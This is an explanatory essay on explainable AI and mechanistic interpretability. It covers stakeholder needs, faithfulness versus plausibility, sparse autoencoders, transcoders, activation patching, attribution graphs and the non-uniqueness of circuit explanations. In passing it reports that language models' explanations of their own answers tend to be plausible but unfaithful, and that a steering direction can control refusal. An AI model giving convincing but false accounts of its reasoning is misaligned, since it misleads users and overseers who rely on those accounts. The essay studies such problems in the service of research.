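# What explanations of neural networks serve the people who need them, and which methods deliver them

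## Who asks for explanations of neural networks, and what do they need to decide?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple calculations. Engineers choose its general layout but don't write its rules by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the program until its outputs fit the training examples. The resulting network often works well, but its builders usually cannot say why it gave one output rather than another. Researchers in explainable AI try to find the reason. Those in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of that field, look for it in the network's internal parts and the causal steps between them. Engineers, doctors, auditors and people refused a loan want explanations to help them make different decisions.

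### Weights, activations and the missing reason

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Once training ends, they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights and a particular input. A single unit (or "neuron") multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and typically outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. If the weights are 0.8 and −0.5, inputs of 2 and 1 give 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.1, and inputs of 0 and 1 give a sum of −0.5, so the unit outputs 0. A layer is a group of such units side by side, and the list of their values for one input is the layer's activation. The next layer takes that list as its input.

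Language models add a complication because they run many times to produce one reply. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens* that such a model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of the Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A language model then turns each token into a long list of numbers, refines the lists layer by layer, and ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program uses these scores to pick one new token, appends it to the text, and runs the whole model again for the next one, so a reply of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred runs.

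Anyone who has a model's files can read every weight. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, count this complete access among the advantages of studying networks over studying brains. But the files don't record which weights training has organised to work together, or for what job, and there can be a great many weights to sort through. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. Looking at single units is of limited help because one unit can respond to several unrelated things. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give this as a reason why researchers now look for patterns spread over many units.

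The part of the image network InceptionV1 that detects curves involves more than 50,000 weights, but researchers eventually described what those weights do in a few English sentences. Early units pick out short stretches of line, and later ones join them into curves. To work this out, the researchers generated images that excited each unit, sorted the units into families, and traced the connections back to the input. They then set the weights of an imitation of the circuit by hand to see whether it behaved the same way. They could read the algorithm off the weights only after they knew what the units stood for.

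### The people who ask

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, sort the audiences for this kind of work by what each of them can do with it. Their list has five entries and leaves out the people on whom a model's decision falls. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, includes these people and describes their need as seeking recourse or contesting the decision. The table below follows Orgad's list and adds them as a sixth group. (What the law entitles them to is a separate matter.)

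| Who asks | What they have to decide | Form of answer they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | Which training data to keep; which behaviours to strengthen or remove | Analysis down to single training examples; methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | How to fix failures in one application | Explanations of particular errors |
| Domain experts, such as doctors | Whether the model's reasoning holds up; whether to change how they work | Explanations in the terms of their own field |
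| End users | Whether to trust an output or override it | A short rationale in everyday language; controls over the model's behaviour |
| Auditors and policymakers | Whether a system meets the rules | A summary of the whole system |
| People affected by a decision | Whether to contest it; what to change before applying again | The smallest change that would have altered the outcome; grounds for a challenge |

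Other classifications divide the groups slightly differently. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts one with users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. The choice of labels matters less than the fact that one person can belong to several groups. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) gives the example of an academic criminologist who belongs to three because she builds a predictive tool, uses it in her own research and worries about its effect on society. The stakeholder interviews that *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) treats as its most relevant evidence also suggest that the groups are not always clearly distinct.

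For this reason, *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh et al., 2021) drops job titles and describes people by what they know and what they need. It divides needs into three levels: long-term goals, nearer objectives that serve those goals, and immediate tasks. This approach fits the criminologist better. Roles are still a useful shorthand, though, because a person's role usually determines what they have the power to change.

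The groups can also want incompatible things. Auditors and regulators tend to ask for formal, rigorous documentation, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that this may conflict with the simplicity end users want.

### One triage model, five questions

In this hypothetical case, a hospital's emergency department uses a neural network to assign arriving patients a level from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait). The network computes the level from a nurse's typed note and the patient's age and vital signs. It assigns level 4 to a 58-year-old woman who arrives with an aching jaw and nausea. Two hours later, a blood test shows that she is having a heart attack, and five people want to know why the network gave her such a low priority.

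The developer who trained the network has to decide what to change in the next version. A good explanation would tell him that the rating relied on several hundred old visits in which jaw pain meant a bad tooth, and that the training set has too few heart attacks that began with jaw pain. The hospital's own engineer cannot retrain the network, so she needs to know whether something went wrong on site. In this case, the nurse had recorded sweating in a separate box on the form, and the hospital's software never passed its contents to the network. Once the engineer knows this, she can fix the software the same day.

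Meanwhile, the emergency doctor is seeing another patient with jaw pain. He needs to be told, in clinical terms, that the network treats jaw pain without other signs as low risk and doesn't receive what nurses record about sweating, so that he can overrule it. A list of dental visits wouldn't help him.

The auditor must decide whether the hospital may keep using the system, and one patient's case gives her very little evidence. She wants to know how often the network gave level 4 or 5 to people who turned out to be having heart attacks, with separate figures for women and men. The patient is deciding whether to complain. She can learn that there was a fault, and roughly where it was, from an explanation such as "If the information about your sweating had reached the network, it would have put you at level 2."

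All five answers are true of the same rating, but few could replace another. They also differ in how much they depend on the network's internals. The engineer found her fault outside the network. The auditor can compute her error rates from inputs and outputs alone. If she suspects that the patient's sex itself lowers the rating, evidence from inside the network could help. Orgad and colleagues cite research suggesting that activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, may reveal when a model relies on demographic details in clinical predictions.

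### Faithful, plausible, understandable, useful

People often call an explanation "good" without saying in what respect. At least four properties can come apart. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network actually computes, and plausible if it convinces its reader; the standard statement of this distinction comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. It is understandable if the reader can follow it. It is useful if it helps the reader with the decision at hand. (Actionability, the test that Orgad and colleagues propose for the whole field, is a stricter relative of usefulness: someone must do something they would not otherwise have done.)

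Suppose the triage system's vendor adds a second model that writes a sentence explaining each rating. Under the level 4 rating it writes "Low urgency because pulse and blood pressure are normal." The doctor understands this at once and finds it convincing, since a colleague might have said the same. Then the engineer changes the pulse and blood pressure in a copy of the record, and the rating stays the same. When she deletes the jaw pain, the rating changes. The explanation is false about the network, and it is worse than no explanation because it draws the doctor's attention away from the symptom that led to the wrong rating.

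Jacovi and Goldberg describe this arrangement, in which a separate text generator learns from explanations that people wrote. Such training rewards explanations for sounding right without ensuring that they are faithful. They argue that when an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, think that language models' explanations of their own answers also tend to be more plausible than faithful, and suspect that training on human approval is partly to blame.

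An explanation can just as easily be accurate but mean nothing to the doctor. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a current method reporting that layers 7 and 9 interact. They call understandability "orthogonal" to faithfulness, meaning that whether an explanation has one doesn't indicate whether it has the other.

An explanation can be faithful and easy to follow and still be useless. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML that calls for the field to settle its foundations before building more methods. The first is a counterfactual explanation based on age or race. "You would have got the loan if you were twenty years younger" may describe the model exactly, but the applicant can't act on it. (An auditor looking for age discrimination could make good use of it, so usefulness always has to be judged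 for a specific user.) The second is a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. The radiologist had already found the lesion, and the map gives no information about risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, but this is rarer. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that a user who only wants to know whether to rely on one particular output may not need a true account of how the model arrived at it. For most of the people in the table, it seems safer to treat faithfulness as necessary but not sufficient, and these researchers take roughly the same position. Faithfulness is also hard to measure, because the existing tests capture different things and the same heat map can pass one and fail another.

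### How often anyone checks

Moshkovitz and colleagues also used two surveys to study what the field does in practice. For the literature survey, they collected papers from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and kept those with words such as "explainable" or "interpretability" in the abstract. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that were mainly about explaining models, which left 617. The main text dates these papers to 2023 and 2024, though the appendix also has a column for ICLR 2025. Finally, they used the language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed.

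According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined their goal. While 56% claimed to test faithfulness, only 11% included a study with human users.

These figures depend on how accurately the language model coded the papers. The researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with the model on 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors on that scale could hardly overturn the 77% figure but could badly distort the 11%, although whether a paper ran a study with people is one of the easier things to tell from its text. The researchers stress that they used the model only to record claims, not to judge merit. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. When they checked two neighbouring conferences, one on computer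 vision and one on language processing, 19% and 20% of papers had user studies, so the 11% partly reflects the choice of conferences.

The second survey asked people with direct experience of explanation methods to describe a recent project. Of 43 respondents, nine had used only inherently interpretable models, whose decision rule a person can read directly. The main results cover the other 34, who could choose several answers to each question. Fifteen of them (44.1%) had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. Eight (23.5%) had not evaluated correctness, some of them because the explanations matched what they expected, so they treated plausibility as evidence of faithfulness.

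Only three of the 34 respondents (8.8%) gave regulatory compliance as a goal, while 20 wanted to understand patterns in data. But the survey reached people who make explanations. About 70% worked in academia, and under a third had produced explanations for non-experts. Patients, loan applicants and regulators might have answered differently, so the survey doesn't show that regulation creates little demand for explanations.

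Still, 44.1% of respondents said the methods had helped significantly with their goals, and another 32.4% said they had helped moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The survey provides little evidence for or against mechanistic interpretability, because only four of the 34 respondents had used it. Most had used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output.

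### The case against starting from the audience

The approaches described so far start with the person asking for an explanation. The philosophers Kästner and Crook think this leaves out what safety most needs. They use "divide and conquer" to describe the usual approach of identifying a context, choosing a method that suits it, and delivering an explanation. They grant that this works for narrow questions, and they count counterfactual explanations among its successes. But they argue that such explanations, however many there are, don't add up to an account of how the system works as a whole. Without that account, they argue, nobody can anticipate what the system will do with an input unlike any it has processed before, and testing can't solve this problem because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

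Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with their accompanying text from the internet. Researchers found that when they stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heat map would correctly show that the label mattered, but not why it outweighed the apple in the classification. Researchers found the explanation inside the model, in units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Once they knew this, the mistake was easy to predict. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner.

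The example is good but supports less than the full claim. One fact about some of CLIP's units explained its error, and the researchers did not need a map of the whole network to find it. The curve detector in InceptionV1, which Kästner and Crook present as proof that the approach can work, likewise sits in the network's first five layers. They concede that mechanistic research takes more time, money and skill, that it may be justified only where the stakes are high, and that the two approaches complement each other. Still, they have identified a real gap in the triage auditor's evidence. Her error rates describe past patients and are of little use for predicting what the network will do when a new illness arrives or the hospital redesigns its form. She might reasonably care about that more than anything else on her list.

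Another reply to the demand for useful explanations is that mechanistic interpretability was never meant to provide them to everyone. Williams and colleagues define the field partly by its aim of scientific understanding that serves "researchers and developers" and does not directly target end users or the public. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt such research from their criticism for the same reason. On this view, a method has not failed if a patient learns nothing from it. She can benefit only indirectly, through a developer who repairs the model or an auditor who refuses to approve it. Kästner and Crook mention another indirect route: lay people's trust in a technology often rests on the belief that someone understands it deeply.

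It is an open question whether outsiders could also get these insights directly. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, treats the complexity of mechanistic methods as a barrier to anyone without advanced expertise. Lincroft and colleagues tried to lower that barrier with a browser tool that lets people inspect and swap a language model's activations without writing code. In an early workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, nine of the ten who finished the exercise found signs of something interesting in the model, but one of them was still "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about its behaviour in general. In a later study with 61 non-experts, the researchers compared the finished tool with an existing interactive guide to how language models are built. Participants who used the new tool were much more likely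 to try their own prompts (21 of 32, compared with 1 of 29) and reported less mental strain, but the test results did not show conclusively which group had learned more. The study measured only learning, and no participant had to make a decision based on what they found.

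## How do mechanistic methods turn a network's internals into an explanation?

The philosophy students who tried PatchLens were swapping lists of unlabeled numbers. To turn such lists into an explanation, researchers have to find patterns in the numbers that a person can name, then work out which ones led to the output. Most mechanistic methods do only one of these jobs. Attribution graphs are meant to do both, but they depend on several simpler tools and on a fairly exact understanding of how a language model processes a sentence.

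### Inside one layer of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for every token in the text, and each layer adds something to that list. Researchers call the running list the residual stream. In the version of GPT-2 that Ladner and Althoff (2026) examine in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, it has 768 numbers per token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer's work as two additions:

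h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the lists that enter the layer, Attn for its attention part, and MLP for a small network called a multilayer perceptron. (The survey leaves out a rescaling step, normalisation, to keep the equations short.)

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention part contains several parallel "heads", and each head computes three short lists of numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update the token "is" in "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a head multiplies the query for "is", number by number, with the key of each token so far and adds up the products. It converts these totals into weights that sum to 1, mixes the values in those proportions, and adds the mixture (after one more multiplication) to the running list for "is". The model predicts the next word from that list, so information about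 Dallas can affect the answer only after attention has moved it there.

The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's list of numbers by a matrix to get a much longer list, applies a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negatives into zeros, to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the layer's neurons.

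Attention and the MLP only add to a token's list of numbers, so the list at any layer equals the starting list plus everything earlier parts have added. If a token enters a layer as (1, 0), attention adds (0.5, 2) and the MLP adds (−0.3, 1), it leaves as (1.2, 3). Researchers can therefore ask how much each part contributed to the final answer. But the contributions are still raw numbers, and nobody can tell what (0.5, 2) represents just by looking at it.

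### Why single neurons are hard to read

Labelling the neurons one by one mostly fails, because so many of them respond to unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents many more features than it has numbers to hold them. In a space of 768 numbers, only 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore give each feature its own direction, spread over many neurons. The features would interfere with one another somewhat, but this works as long as only a few are present at a time. Each neuron then takes part in many features, which is why its activity is hard to interpret on its own.

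Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways. They are similarly careful about the related idea that concepts correspond to directions. The idea holds well for some concepts, but researchers have found others that don't fit it.

### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small added network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

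z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants, and training sets all of them. The list z is longer than h, often several times as long, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the SAE to make this quantity small, on average, over activations from a large body of text:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. No one specifies in advance which concepts the SAE's features should represent.

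Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the SAE has learned three features: "Texas" with the direction (1, 0), "legal text" with (−0.6, 0.8), and "French" with (−0.6, −0.8). To keep the arithmetic short, let the encoder use the same three directions and set the constants to zero. For the activation (−1.2, 1.6), the encoder computes:

- Texas: 1 × (−1.2) + 0 × 1.6 = −1.2, which becomes 0
- Legal text: (−0.6) × (−1.2) + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2
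- French: (−0.6) × (−1.2) + (−0.8) × 1.6 = −0.56, which becomes 0

Only "legal text" is active, with a strength of 2. The decoder multiplies the "legal text" direction by 2 and gets (−1.2, 1.6), exactly the original. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

The sparsity penalty matters because other recipes produce the same activation. Texas at 1.2, legal text at 3 and French at 1 also add up to (−1.2, 1.6). But their strengths sum to 5.2, which gives a loss of 0.52, so training favours the shorter recipe. The example also shows why single numbers were so hard to interpret, since the first number is −1.2 for this legal text and would be the same for an equally strong French one.

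The reconstruction is less accurate when features occur together. A Texan contract with both features at strength 2 gives the activation (2, 0) + (−1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, 1.6). The encoder picks the right two features but assigns each a strength of 0.8 instead of 2, so the rebuilt activation is (0.32, 0.64), much smaller than the original. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so their feature directions can be much closer to perpendicular and interfere less.

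The penalty also causes what Barez and colleagues call shrinkage, in which an SAE can lower its loss by slightly underestimating the strength of every feature. Penalising the number of active features instead of their total strength would avoid this, but that number changes in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. One popular variant avoids the problem by keeping only the k strongest features for each activation and setting the rest to zero, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

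Training does not name the directions it produces in a network. To name one of these features, researchers run a large collection of text through the model, gather the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and have a language model summarise what those passages have in common. If the passages mention Houston, Lubbock and the Alamo, the label might be "Texas". The label is therefore a guess from examples, usually the ones with the strongest activation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) generally found labels written by people more reliable than automated ones, but people also have to compromise. In studying how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the researchers included in their "Michael Jordan" group a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

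An SAE can show which candidate features are present in an activation, but further tests are needed to establish whether the model uses them and whether a second SAE would find the same ones.

### Imitating a layer's computation

SAEs describe an activation at one point in the network, but not how the network got from one activation to the next. Transcoders address this by imitating the MLP. The equations look almost the same, except that the input is what enters the MLP and the target is what comes out:

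MLP(h′) ≈ W_dec ReLU(W_enc h′ + b_enc) + b_dec

Each transcoder feature works like a rule that adds an output direction to the running list when its input pattern is present. A transcoder can therefore suggest which input patterns lead to which outputs, though the MLP may compute those outputs differently.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, use a version they call a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the running list at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the resulting explanations, because a concept that persists through ten layers doesn't need ten separate features. But cross-layer transcoders take a lot of computing to train. For Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, Barez and colleagues put the figure at about 3,844 hours on H100s, which are high-end AI chips.

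To test how well the imitation works, the researchers replaced every MLP in an 18-layer test model with their largest cross-layer transcoder and compared the most likely next token. The two versions agreed on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or at least 80% confident. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts needs checking before anyone relies on it.

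### Probes, patching and steering

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides mechanistic methods into those that only observe a network and those that change something inside it. Probes are of the first kind. Researchers collect activations from inputs whose labels they already know, such as sentences with and without a negation, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about negation, but the model may not use it. Probes are older than the mechanistic field, but its researchers adopted them, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that people now often class them as mechanistic.

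Activation patching tests for use directly. Researchers replace one internal value, often with the value from a run on a different input, let the rest of the network continue as normal, and watch the output. The effect is a subtraction:

effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

M can be any measure of the output. For the Dallas sentence it could be the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". Say this is 4 in the normal run. The researchers then run the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", copy one layer's activation from that run into the Dallas run, and see M fall to −1. The effect is 5, and that activation evidently carried something about which city the sentence named. (The numbers are invented.)

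A large effect is direct causal evidence that a part mattered on this input, but it doesn't show what the part computes. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the part may be irrelevant or another part may have compensated for the change. Researchers can also patch single connections between parts, but there are so many connections that researchers often estimate the effects instead. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection from two forward runs and one backward pass. It assumes that the output changes in proportion to each internal change, which isn't always true.

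Steering instead starts with a known direction and uses it to change the model's behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. They have found, for example, a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. This shows that the direction can control refusal but, as Barez and colleagues point out, not that it is the only or the complete way the model represents refusal.

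### Drawing the graph

An attribution graph links a transcoder's named features by their calculated influence on one another for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one in four steps.

The researchers start by replacing the MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder. Then, for the prompt they are studying, they fix the attention weights and normalisation at their values from the original model's run, and wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, they add the difference back as an "error node". The corrected model matches the original exactly on this prompt, but only because the researchers have added back what the transcoder missed. Nobody can interpret an error node, though its size gives some idea of how much the explanation leaves out.

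With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another becomes simple multiplication:

influence of s on t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has strength 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, so it contributes 1.5. A "say a capital" feature contributes another 0.8, for a total of 2.3, and "say Austin" becomes active if that total is above its threshold. The graph shows every such contribution as an arrow, along with arrows from the words of the prompt and to the possible outputs.

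Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers finish by pruning the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain.

Because attention is held fixed, the graph shows what information attention carried from one token to another, but not why the model attended where it did. In one of the researchers' examples, the prompt gives "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the N of its abbreviation, and the model adds "DAG". The graph traces D, A and G back to their words, but "National" has hardly any influence in it. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which their method cannot explain.

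### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model. Given the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might have taken the same steps, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text, and its output would be the same either way.

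The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, computed the graph for the sentence, and looked up the text examples for the features in it. They labelled the features by hand and merged those with related meanings into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the simplified diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both lines meet at "say Austin". The diagram also contains a shortcut to Austin that bypasses Texas. This evidence suggests that the model both reasons in two steps and draws on a more direct association.

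So far this describes only the stand-in. To test it on the real model, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its original strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The two lines in the diagram therefore seem to be separate in the real model too.

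In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced one state with another. They made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. When they inhibited "Texas" in the Dallas sentence and activated "California", the model answered "Sacramento". A model that looks up the capital of whatever state is active should give that answer, and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could hardly have produced it. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this part of the model.

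Some of this evidence is less independent of the graph than the rest, because the researchers' method of intervening forces any effect on features before a chosen layer to agree with the graph, whatever the model would have done by itself. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the model's actual output, which the method doesn't constrain in this way. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. The tests still don't show how much of the answer came from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut.

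Other results fit their explanations less well. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the same model adds 36 and 59. Their graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum, which combine to give 95. When they inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These interventions are better evidence that the paths are separate than they are for any exact account of how each path works.

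The Dallas example was also selected because the method worked on it. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. The estimate is their own impression, not the result of a formal test. A success rate this low is acceptable for researchers who want to learn how language models work, since they can choose prompts on which the method succeeds. But an auditor has to explain a particular failure, and the method may well not work on it.

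### What the reader receives

Patching and probing produce scores. A probe's accuracy of 93% is easy to read, but readers need training to know it doesn't show that the model acts on what the probe detects. An SAE produces a list of labelled features with their strengths, which is harder to understand than it looks. The labels are short guesses, and Ladner and Althoff point out that such interpretations come from a stand-in network, whose active features can change when someone rewords the input sentence.

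A person with no training can follow the finished Dallas diagram in a minute, and it answers a question they might ask. But specialists must first choose the labels, group the features and decide what to leave out. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping and found no method that covered all the cases they needed. The interactive version, which shows the pruned graph with the examples behind each label, takes some time to learn, as its makers acknowledge. An open-source program, *circuit-tracer*, now computes the graphs for any model with ready-made transcoders, displays them in the same interface and lets users change a feature and watch the output. It saves users a great deal of programming, but they must still interpret the graphs themselves.

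Suppose the vendor of the triage system gave the emergency doctor a diagram in which "jaw pain" leads to "dental problem" and "dental problem" leads to "level 4". He could read it easily and would probably find it plausible. But he couldn't tell whether the feature labelled "dental problem" also responds to something else, how large the error nodes were, or whether anyone had tested the links on the original network. The developer could check all of this, given access to the model, a suitable transcoder and some practice with the interface. Newer methods use a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. The doctor wouldn't need a diagram then, but he would be no better able to check the explanation.

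## Do mechanistic explanations describe what the network really does?

An explanation taken from a network's internals can fail in at least three ways. It can misdescribe the computation, as when the vendor's diagram shows "dental problem" causing a level 4 rating that actually came from the patient's age. It can be one of many that fit equally well, so a second research team would have drawn a different diagram and defended it with the same tests. It can also change when nothing relevant has changed, for instance when the nurse types "sore jaw" instead of "aching jaw". The emergency doctor can't detect these failures by looking at the diagram. Researchers have tested for them, mostly in small networks, and found them to be common.

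### Right output, wrong steps

Researchers often call an explanation faithful because it gives the same outputs as the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this behavioural faithfulness and argues that the field should aim for a stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness. An explanation meets this standard to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs.

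Even a function as simple as "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1, can be computed in more than one way. One method checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true.

| Inputs A, B | "At least one", "both" | "Only A", "only B" | Output of either method |
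|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

When two methods give the same output for every input, no test of outputs can show which one a network uses. If the network uses the first, an explanation based on the second will match its outputs but misdescribe how it computes them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think explanatory faithfulness is well defined because a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the computations it performs on its learned representations. They call the idealised version of this the "ur-explanation", and researchers' accounts of the network can be right or wrong about it. This is a good argument against the view that all accounts of a network's internals are equally good, but it doesn't tell researchers how to choose between two simplified accounts. The complete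 list of activations matches the network perfectly but helps nobody, so every usable explanation leaves something out, and two explanations may leave out different things and match the rest equally well.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine the values of its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They fix the behaviour to be explained, the kind of explanation and the standard it must meet, then ask whether only one explanation does. They count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

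Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. It is small enough that they could test every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and they found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then listed every way to label its neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations. They found 45,543 labellings in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

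The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. For this stricter test, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked that the two outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 placements in the network that passed perfectly, including some for each. So even experiments on the network's internals did not show which algorithm it used.

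The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

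The counts don't measure how much the explanations differ, and some may differ by a single connection. Real models also compute more than XOR. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though the decline was no longer clear beyond four gates. But they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They accept that their networks are very different from language models, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

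### Two circuits for the same task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2. They used a standard task in which the model reads text such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" and should score "Mary" higher than "John". A circuit had to do this with every other connection set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

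This produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total. Both produced the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, which is 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either circuit and close to the overlap expected by chance. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and scored at least 91%.

Other ways of finding circuits were also unreliable. One program found different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it tested the attention heads. Another found different circuits when they changed only the names in the sentences, which should not affect how the model solves the task.

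Still, a common core is more plausible than it seems from the 4.1% alone. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from GPT-2, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 shared connections account for much of the second circuit's performance, or the other parts left in the model interfere with it. Another result favours the first explanation. Only 11 connections appeared in every one of 20 circuits, and those 11 alone got more than 90% of the sentences right.

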